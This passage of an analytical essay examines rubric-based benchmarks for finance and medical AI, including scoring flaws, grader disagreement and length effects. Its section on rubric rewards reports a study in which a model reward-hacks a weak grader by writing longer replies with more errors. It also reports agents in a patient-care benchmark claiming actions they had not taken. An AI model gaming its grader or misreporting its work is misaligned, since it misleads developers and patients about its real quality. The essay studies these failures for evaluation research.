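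Real rubrics have the same weakness. Another BIGFINANCEBENCH question concerns Udemy, an online course seller whose business customers pay $527.20 million a year. Under the question's assumptions, existing customers will spend 97% as much next year, which is the current rate among large customers, and new ones will add $25 million. Revenue would then be $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%. This percentage is worth 10 of the rubric's 32 points. Dividing the increase by next year's revenue instead of this year's would give 1.71%, which is wrong, but the answer would still score 22/32, or 69%. For the Spotify question, the total is worth only 5 of 31 points, so an answer with a mistake in the final addition would still score 84%.

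An early mistake in the Udemy question loses far more points than a late one. Udemy also publishes a rate of 93% for all its business customers. A model that mistakenly used this rate would calculate a fall of 2.3% instead of a rise and earn at most 6 of the 32 points, because the criteria require exact values for every later step. German examiners are not allowed to count an error twice in this way. The harsh result is easier to defend here, since anyone relying on the answer would think a growing business was shrinking.

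Wang and colleagues report two scores, one for the rubric and one for the final answer. Across ten models, the rubric score averaged 16 percentage points higher. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 shared the best rubric score, 58.8%, but GPT-5.5 got 44.3% of the final answers right and Claude 41.5%. In 41 of the 45 pairs of models, the same model was ahead on both scores. In one of the other four, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right final answer more often than Gemini 3 Flash (34.9% versus 26.2%) but had a slightly lower rubric score.

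The rubric is still useful for finding where an answer went wrong. When they found all the right inputs and definitions, nine of the ten models earned 84% to 88% of the calculation points. The weaker models mostly fell behind earlier, by choosing the wrong document, period or definition. A developer who saw only the final answers might have worked on the models' arithmetic instead.

Final figures are also easier to grade consistently, and a person can check one in seconds. The benchmark's two grader models agreed on whether the final answer was correct with a kappa of at least 0.95 for every model tested. They differed more on rubric scores. One grader's scores for GPT-5.5 were 5.3 points higher than the other's, enough to move it from third place to first.

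Finance Agent v2 uses a single score, which drops to 0 if an answer fails a dealbreaker, meaning a fact or figure that a satisfactory answer must include. In the valuation example, the misplaced decimal point would lower the score from 75% to 0 if the value were a dealbreaker. Answers that pass all the dealbreakers can still earn partial credit.

### Tests of analysts' work

The original Finance Agent, described in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025), had 537 questions from experts at banks, hedge funds and startups. Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) in May with 64.37%, but scored 51.51% on version 2, which has harder questions, tighter tolerances and the dealbreaker rule. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026), which applies the approach to companies about to go public, notes that OpenAI cited a Finance Agent score of 60.0% when it launched GPT-5.5.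 That model scored 51.76% on version 2, so a Finance Agent score is hard to interpret without the version number.

By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.40%. The best model scored 84.8% on comparing a company's results with earlier expectations, but only 34.5% on building financial models, where the answer depends on a long chain of choices and calculations. Vals AI has since moved to version 2.1 and no longer runs version 2 on new models. It has also retired its *CorpFin* benchmark (2026), a test of long loan agreements, because scores had stopped improving, with the best at 73.19%. Scores could have stopped that far below 100% because the questions are very hard or because some reference answers are wrong, and the scores alone can't show which.

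APEX and ProfBench, both from 2025, applied rubrics like HealthBench's to longer professional tasks. APEX covers investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, while ProfBench covers scientific and business reports. Akyürek and colleagues list 200 tasks and 5,818 criteria for APEX, and 80 tasks and 2,448 criteria for ProfBench, so both have about 30 criteria per task. Only ProfBench is public. A 2026 successor to APEX, APEX-Agents, tests systems that use software tools. Lau and colleagues report that graders typically apply fewer than three criteria to each of its banking tasks, so the decision on one criterion can change a task's score by a third or more.

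BankerToolBench tests whether an AI agent can produce the spreadsheets, slides and reports that a senior banker might request from a junior one. It has 100 tasks, and most of its rubrics have more than 100 criteria. Bankers took five hours per task on average and 21 hours at most. The bankers who helped to design the benchmark had complained that unusable work could score highly on earlier benchmarks because their rubrics were incomplete. Even with these longer rubrics, GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, met just over half of the criteria, but bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. A score of 50% is therefore a poor guide to how much of a banker's time the model would save.

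FrontierFinance has 220 questions about investment research and 11,543 criteria, each labelled with the kind of source behind it. Samaya, which created the benchmark, reports the highest score, 56.0%, for its own system. Claude Fable 5 led the general models with 49.2%. The two hardest categories were searching the market for investments that fit a description, where the best score was 33%, and researching whole industries or economies, where it was 39%. These categories also rely heavily on the experts' professional knowledge, the source of 20% and 32% of their criteria, respectively. The low scores may reflect difficult research, but some of the missing points may be for things that only the question's author would have included.

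| Benchmark | Tasks | How graders decide | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIGFINANCEBENCH | 928 | Rubric and final answer scored separately | 58.8% on rubrics, 44.3% on final answers |
| Finance Agent v2 | 927 | Weighted criteria with dealbreakers | 65.4%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| FrontierFinance | 220 | Yes-or-no criteria with labelled sources | 56.0%, Samaya's own system |
| BankerToolBench | 100 | Usually 100 or more weighted criteria | Just over half of criteria, GPT-5.4 |

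Experts chose many of these tasks because they were hard. BIGFINANCEBENCH includes only questions that at least two AI systems had failed. The scores therefore understate how often a model would succeed on an analyst's ordinary questions.

### Advice, and one rubric in detail

Suppose a 62-year-old asks whether to move her savings into shares. The answer depends on when she will need the money, what other income she has, how she would react to a large loss, and the tax rules where she lives. A grader can check the fee calculation exactly, since a fund that charges 1.5% a year would cost her $3,000 a year on savings of $200,000. The rest of the advice needs a rubric that rewards asking for the missing facts and accepts more than one sensible plan.

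A finance rubric also needs a pass/fail check for faults such as promising a return. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on recurring financial work, checks for unsupported assurances that a loan will be approved or an investment will pay off, and for decisions that exceed the agent's professional role. Its rubric allows conclusions to take different forms if the evidence supports them.

PRBench also contains advice for professionals. Akyürek and colleagues publish the full rubric for a question about a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which divides the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash by the net cash it would have to pay out during 30 days of stress. Regulators generally require a ratio of at least 100%. The user asks how to stay above the minimum without forced asset sales if government bonds lose value and lenders demand more collateral. After a first reply, the user asks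 which warning signs to set, working backward from the point of failure, and exactly which steps would keep the ratio steady during payment deadlines.

The rubric for the second reply has 17 criteria worth 124 points. The criteria fall into three groups, though a bank treasurer might put one or two of them in a different group.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| **Facts and reasoning that can be right or wrong** | **31** |
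| Gives the formula for the ratio | 10 |
| Puts same-day secured borrowing before longer borrowing | 7 |
| Explains how to exchange collateral for better collateral | 7 |
| States whether each step raises liquid assets or lowers outflows | 7 |
| **Things the user asked for** | **45** |
| Defines one point of failure | 10 |
| Gives at least three numerical warning signs | 10 |
| Works back from the point of failure to choose them | 9 |
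| Recommends secured borrowing arranged in advance | 7 |
| Names at least two payment deadlines | 6 |
| Adds charges for new trades that worsen liquidity | 3 |
| **Items from the expert's own list** | **48** |
| Includes all four named steps | 10 |
| Names at least three measures to monitor | 8 |
| Names at least two of six ways to time payments | 7 |
| States at least five of seven assumptions | 7 |
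| Assigns each step to a named role | 7 |
| Says how soon each step would work | 5 |
| Gives a backup if secured borrowing shrinks | 4 |

Only a quarter of the points depend on facts or reasoning that could be wrong, and only the formula criterion is labeled "Financial Accuracy". A response that got the formula wrong but met every other criterion would score 114/124, or 92%. A response that met every criterion in the first two groups but none from the expert's list would score 61%.

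Even the first group tests correctness only loosely. The fourth criterion requires the response to state the effect of each step, so a literal grader would accept a response that got every effect backwards. Any three numbers could count as warning signs, including some that would appear too late for the bank to act. The rubric has no penalties, so a false statement lowers the score only if it causes the response to miss a criterion. One criterion gives a ratio above 186% as an example of a warning, although a ratio that high would normally mean the bank has plenty of liquid assets.

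The expert's list is sensible, and a bank's plan probably should say who does what. But a treasurer who already has a team in place might not want the job assignments, which are worth 7 points. The 10-point criterion for the four steps is harder to defend. One of the steps is "portfolio rotation/asset sales", and the user wanted to avoid forced sales. A planned sale isn't a forced one, so it's reasonable for the expert to include sales, but it's also reasonable for a response to leave them out. That response would lose all 10 points, even if it covered the other three steps perfectly.

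A better version would keep the formula as a gate and replace "states whether" with the correct effect of each step. It would also include figures for the user's bank. For example, if the bank had $120 billion in liquid assets and $100 billion in outflows, its ratio would be 120%. A 6% fall in the value of the assets would lower the ratio to 112.8%, which a grader could check exactly. The list of suggestions could stay, but each would carry less weight, and answers would also get credit for good steps that the author had not thought of.

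### Answers that go out of date

The correct answer to "What was revenue in the latest quarter?" changes four times a year. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. A benchmark can include only questions whose answers never change, which excludes much of finance. It can limit the model to a fixed collection of documents, as BankerToolBench does by giving each task a historical date and hiding everything published later. Or it can date each question and have the model answer as if it were that day, as FrontierFinance does. The third option lets the model search the ordinary web, but the model may then find information that nobody had on that date.

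Wang and colleagues also tied their questions to specific dates and told their question writers not to use phrases such as "the latest quarter". One question, about Dayforce, still asks about "last year", and its rubric gives 2 points for taking this to mean 2024. A model answering in late 2026 might reasonably look for the 2025 accounts and miss most of the other criteria as well.

Companies sometimes restate earlier results, so a date doesn't always identify the right figure. Revenue for 2023 may be one number in that year's report and another in the next year's, after the company has sold a division. The question or the criterion then has to name the report. Recent documents protect a benchmark from memorised answers only for a while. The original Finance Agent concentrated on documents from 2024 onwards, after most models' training data ended, but newer models may have trained on them.

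### Forecasts

FrontierFinance leaves out questions about future events, partly because information published later on the web could reveal the answers. Some questions in BIGFINANCEBENCH look like forecasts, including the one about Udemy's revenue, but they supply the assumptions and require only the calculation. For a true forecast, graders can use a rubric before the event to check whether the model used relevant evidence, considered what usually happens in similar cases and gave a probability.

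Afterwards, a grader can compare that probability with the outcome. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the two, so lower is better. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the cut happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If such cuts happen 70% of the time, always answering 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while always answering 100% gives 0.30. A model that states its uncertainty therefore scores better, but only over many forecasts.

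Trading results are a less reliable measure of forecasting. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues tested leading models in live currency markets, where no model could have memorised the outcome. But luck has a large effect in short contests. If ten models with no skill each had an even chance of making money in any month, there would be a 15% chance that at least one made money six months in a row. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) use AI systems to produce readable explanations of what moves share prices. An economist can then examine the reasoning as well as the returns, and may recognise a rule that worked only by chance.

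## What a rising score shows and what it does not

HealthBench is older than the legal and financial benchmarks that copied it, so it has the longest record of how a rubric score changes over time. When OpenAI released it in May 2025, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 out of 100 on the full set, GPT-4o scored 32 and o3 scored 60. OpenAI graded all three the same way, and the 44-point rise is far too large to be noise. Within about two years, models had become much better at writing replies that meet physicians' criteria.

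### Scores since 2025

Later scores are harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI reported an unadjusted score of 52.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the full set, lower than o3's 60. OpenAI's models probably didn't get worse at medicine in 15 months. The size of the length adjustment implies that GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged only about 1,500 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol also replaced a fast model, so it may have spent less time reasoning than o3 did.

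GPT-5.6 Sol also has three different length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional. The website LLM Reference lists 60.5 from the model's launch in July, OpenAI's August update gave 54.0, and a comparison in November gave 59.1. Such tests can differ in the version, the amount of reasoning and the grader. LLM Reference warns that the July figure isn't comparable with the scores in Anthropic's documents.

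In the November comparison, GPT-5-mini was the grader and every model answered without extended reasoning. The comparison included Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google, both before and after another developer trained it further for medicine.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
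| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B after medical training | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |

Before scores are adjusted for length, the retrained Gemma model beats both commercial models on HealthBench Hard. After adjustment, it is 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemma's replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Medical training raised Gemma's score on Hard by 18.9 points before adjustment but only 6.8 after it, a reduction of nearly two thirds.

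The gain was also uneven. On Hard, the retrained model's score for context awareness rose from 9 to 36 and its score for completeness from 21 to 46. Accuracy rose less, from 35 to 44, and communication quality fell slightly. A hospital that saw only the total might assume the model had become much more accurate.

Some changes in a score have nothing to do with the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests of that model, on September 3 and revised the card's HealthBench values on September 22 because the original evaluations had been misconfigured.

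For most users, the free model matters more than the best available one. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for free users, performed about as well on health questions as its frontier reasoning models (Çıtak, 2026). The claim rests on OpenAI's own benchmarks, but if it is right, the progress has reached many more people.

### What the physicians' scores can support

Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13 on the original HealthBench. When OpenAI gave physicians model-written replies to work from, they scored 31 with replies from an older generation of models and 48 with replies from a newer one. Their scores therefore depended heavily on the text they started with. These figures alone don't show whether the physicians improved that text, because they don't include the scores of the unedited replies.

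Physicians' score of 13 partly reflects how briefly they write. HealthBench Professional offers a fairer comparison because its specialists had web access and unlimited time. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that these specialists scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. They were 4.4 points behind GPT-5.4, whereas unaided physicians on the original test were 47 points behind o3.

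The two tests have different questions, so no single cause explains the narrower gap. But time, sources and a matching specialty should all help a physician, and so should the length adjustment, which adds 3.5 points to the score of an 800-character reply on HealthBench Professional.

The choice of questions put the models at a disadvantage. Hicks and colleagues made conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool of 15,079. In about a third of the final cases, physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail. The models' lead over physicians might well be larger on an ordinary sample of clinicians' questions.

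Choosing questions this way can also exaggerate later progress. Some questions will have looked difficult only because the model happened to answer them badly, and the same model might answer them well on a second attempt. The next model then scores a few points higher even if it is no better. This effect should be small if the designers sampled several replies to each question before calling it difficult.

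These results show that a model's written reply can meet more of a physician's criteria than another physician's reply does. They don't show that the model would do better than a physician in a clinic, where the physician can hear that a patient is short of breath, examine her and ask her to come back.

### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. The model writes several replies to a question, a grader model scores them against the rubric, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can reinforce replies that score well only because of a weakness in the grader or the rubric. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without an improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

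For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader, and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. They repeated both runs with science questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded samples of the replies against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

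With the weak grader, the medical model's training score kept rising, while its score from the three stronger models levelled off. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly counted as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same problem. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 after 200 steps, then slipped to 27.7. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. A developer watching only the weak grader's scores would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

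Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to recommend a malaria test the same day and explain why it is urgent. A grader may accept a reply that recommends the test without explaining the urgency. It may accept "see a doctor today", assuming that the doctor will order the test. Or it may accept a general paragraph about illnesses caught while travelling. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

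#### A better grader is not enough

A good grader can still apply an incomplete rubric. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three judge models compare a model's replies from before and after its training with the strong grader, both with and without the rubric. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 82% when they did not.

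They also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric, on the study's own medical questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Own questions, before | Own questions, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
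| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Much of this gain comes from longer replies. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on the study's own questions and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, while the HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. OpenAI's length adjustment, which may not be the right one for Qwen, would lower these scores to 20.8 and 22.2, leaving 1.4 points of the 9.6-point gain.

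Longer replies also contained more incorrect claims, but the share of a reply's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of the rubric's content requirements it met. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The added errors still matter because a patient could act on any one of them.

The judges' instructions make the decline in quality look larger than it is. The judges scored factual correctness by counting errors, with the lowest mark for five or more, and were told to prefer a short, accurate reply to a long one with several mistakes. A reply that became nearly three times as long would lose marks even if its error rate stayed the same. No physician took part in this comparison, and no training run was repeated. Human judges may not prefer brevity, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to favour longer answers.

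The content of the rubrics is a likely cause of the problem. In the set used for training, about 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is better balanced, at 76% and 22.5%, and judgments made with and without its rubrics conflicted less. On its questions, the judges preferred the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric and the untrained one 57% of the time without it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a different balance, so they haven't shown that the balance causes the difference.

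Another result suggests how much a rubric score depends on guessing what the rubric's author wanted. The three stronger models gave the untrained model's reply 25 points out of 100 when it saw only the question, and 75 when the researchers also gave it the medical rubric. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 38. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because many criteria contain the fact that the reply must state. But criteria such as "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" require no difficult medical knowledge, so the model only needed to know that they were on the list.

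#### Ways to limit the damage

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without paying for three stronger graders. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and a program compares how likely the model is to write the same text with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger graders gave their highest scores. This comparison can show that training with a weak grader has stopped improving the model, but it can't detect a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

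Another option is to change how the rubric produces the reward. During one stage of training, the developer that retrained Gemma tried both additive scoring, as in HealthBench, and having the grader read the whole rubric and give a single overall mark.

| Reward during training | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
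| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

When trained with points for each criterion, the model led by nearly six points on Hard before the length adjustment and trailed by 28 after it. Judging from the adjustment, its replies averaged about 8,700 characters, roughly twice the length of the others. Additive scoring rewards every correct fact, whereas a grader giving one overall mark may see little reason to raise it for a twentieth. But an overall mark doesn't show which criterion a reply failed, so it makes sense to train with overall marks and test with a separate mark for each criterion.

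Training on rubrics can also weaken other skills. One such training method raised the HealthBench Hard score of another open model, Qwen3-32B, from 9.5 to 33.2, but the model's accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice medical exam fell from 22.4% to 17.6%.

### Tuning a system to one test

A developer can also raise a score without training a model. MDIA, a system from the company TietAI, uses Google's Gemini models in a seven-step process. The first step looks up information in medical databases, the next chooses specialist or general instructions for the question, and later ones write and check the reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that MDIA scored 62.7 on HealthBench Professional, 3.7 points above ChatGPT for Clinicians. They don't consider the lead conclusive, because the standard error of their score is about 2.3 points.

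MDIA's writing step aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceeds 4,000, which would keep OpenAI's length deduction small. But the scoring formula that Cruz and Rey-Blanco give has no length adjustment. If MDIA's 62.7 is unadjusted and OpenAI's 59.0 is adjusted, an average reply of about 3,270 characters would be enough to erase MDIA's lead once the deduction is applied.

Their most useful finding is that the software that runs the test can change the score. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request to turn earlier advice into a table. The software they first used passed on only the last message, so the system had to make the table without the earlier advice. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score of an earlier version of MDIA from 61.0 to 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, and from 52.2 to 58.5 with GPT-5. The software and the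 choice of grader each changed the score by more than MDIA's lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also improved MDIA by studying where it lost points on this benchmark. They added special instructions for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology because these fields had the most points left to gain. A list of safety checks includes very specific items, such as not putting oil in an infant's ear. Adding sensible advice that was missing is a normal way to improve a product, but if the developers learned what to add from the test's own cases, the score overstates how well MDIA would do on 525 new cases.

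PRBench has a private set of tasks to help detect whether a system has been tuned to the public ones. If a system gains ten points on the public tasks and two on the private ones, most of its improvement probably came from tuning. This comparison only works if experts write both sets in the same way. The benchmark's owner also has to limit how often developers can submit a system, or they could learn from the private scores too.

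### Should treatment outcomes decide?

Private tasks protect against tuning, but they don't help if the criteria are wrong. Kaul and Khurshid argue that agreement between a grader and physicians is weak evidence that either is right. They want to use patients' outcomes to judge that instead.

They illustrate this with 5,105 HealthBench cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether a reply was factually accurate. All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If all three were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in the rest, its accuracy would be 66% and the physicians' almost 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead right every time, the physicians' accuracy would be 78.5%. The measured agreement would be the same either way. Neither extreme is likely, but the data can't show where between them the true accuracies fall.

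Kaul and Khurshid also question whether the criteria physicians write match what they would do in practice. Guidelines support most of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, but in large studies, actual care followed guidelines only an estimated 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is poor care, but some may be good judgment about a particular patient, which a benchmark should reward.

They give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium, who often missed her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. She was taking another, furosemide, to treat the swelling, and it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence's system recommended more furosemide and described its answer as guideline-directed. ChatGPT for Clinicians also missed the connection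 between her drugs and her symptoms. A rubric based only on the guideline could have given points for the higher dose.

Tests based on real outcomes are rare. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models and found only 16 reusable benchmarks that concern treatment and use real outcomes. They propose asking models to predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trials exist, they would use patient records the model hasn't seen.

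Predicting trial results would test only part of what makes health advice good. Predicting that one drug prevents more strokes than another requires knowledge of treatment, but it doesn't show whether a model would notice that a user has left out her other medicines, or would explain insulin to someone who fears needles. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people should remain the judges of qualities such as empathy. They also acknowledge that trials have flaws, including unrepresentative patients and results that describe an average instead of an individual. Another problem is that a model may have read the published result of a trial it is supposed to predict.

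Measuring the chatbot's effect on users' health would be more convincing but much slower. Suppose 2% of users with a certain complaint suffer serious harm, and better advice would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company would probably have replaced the model by the time the trial finished.

Outcome data would therefore be most useful as a basis for the rubrics' criteria. If trials show that a treatment works, the criterion should rely on the trials over a physician's opinion, and cite them. Physicians would still have to write the criteria about asking questions, explaining risks and choosing what to say first.

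### Whole conversations and finished work

HealthBench's conversations are fixed, so it can't test whether a model would have asked the right question earlier in the conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon's health AI group, tests whole conversations. A language model plays a patient with a medical record and a personality. The system being tested talks to this patient and can use 15 simulated tools, for example to book appointments or manage prescriptions.

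Suppose a patient asks for an appointment next week and mentions feeling dizzy since starting a new medicine. One system books the appointment correctly. Another asks how bad the dizziness is, finds a dangerous combination of medicines and arranges an urgent video call. A test that checks only whether the booking succeeded might give both systems full marks.

Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models through 1,200 such scenarios. A panel of grader models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using the same 102 criteria. The models differed most clearly in triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%. Models often handled an administrative request without asking about symptoms, and the weakest ones sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. The strongest model scored 4.25 out of 5 overall.

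Vatanparvar and colleagues report 79% to 93% adjacent agreement between the panel and licensed clinicians, meaning that their scores differed by at most one point. This standard is lenient, since two sides choosing at random among 3, 4 and 5 would meet it 78% of the time. Another limitation is that the simulated patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would. But the benchmark detects when a model competently carries out the wrong action, which HealthBench can't do.

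GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests finished work instead. Professionals from many occupations compare a document or other product made by a model with one made by a human expert, and choose the better one without knowing who made which. This comes closer than a rubric to the decision an employer faces. *BankerToolBench* showed that work can meet half of a long rubric and still be unfit to send to a client.

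However, a win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are. Two models might each beat the human expert half the time, but one might lose because of clumsy wording and the other because it recommends a drug dose ten times too high. To address this, physicians could combine the two methods. They would first choose between a model's reply and a colleague's of similar length, without seeing the rubric, and then use the rubric to identify what went wrong in the replies they rejected.
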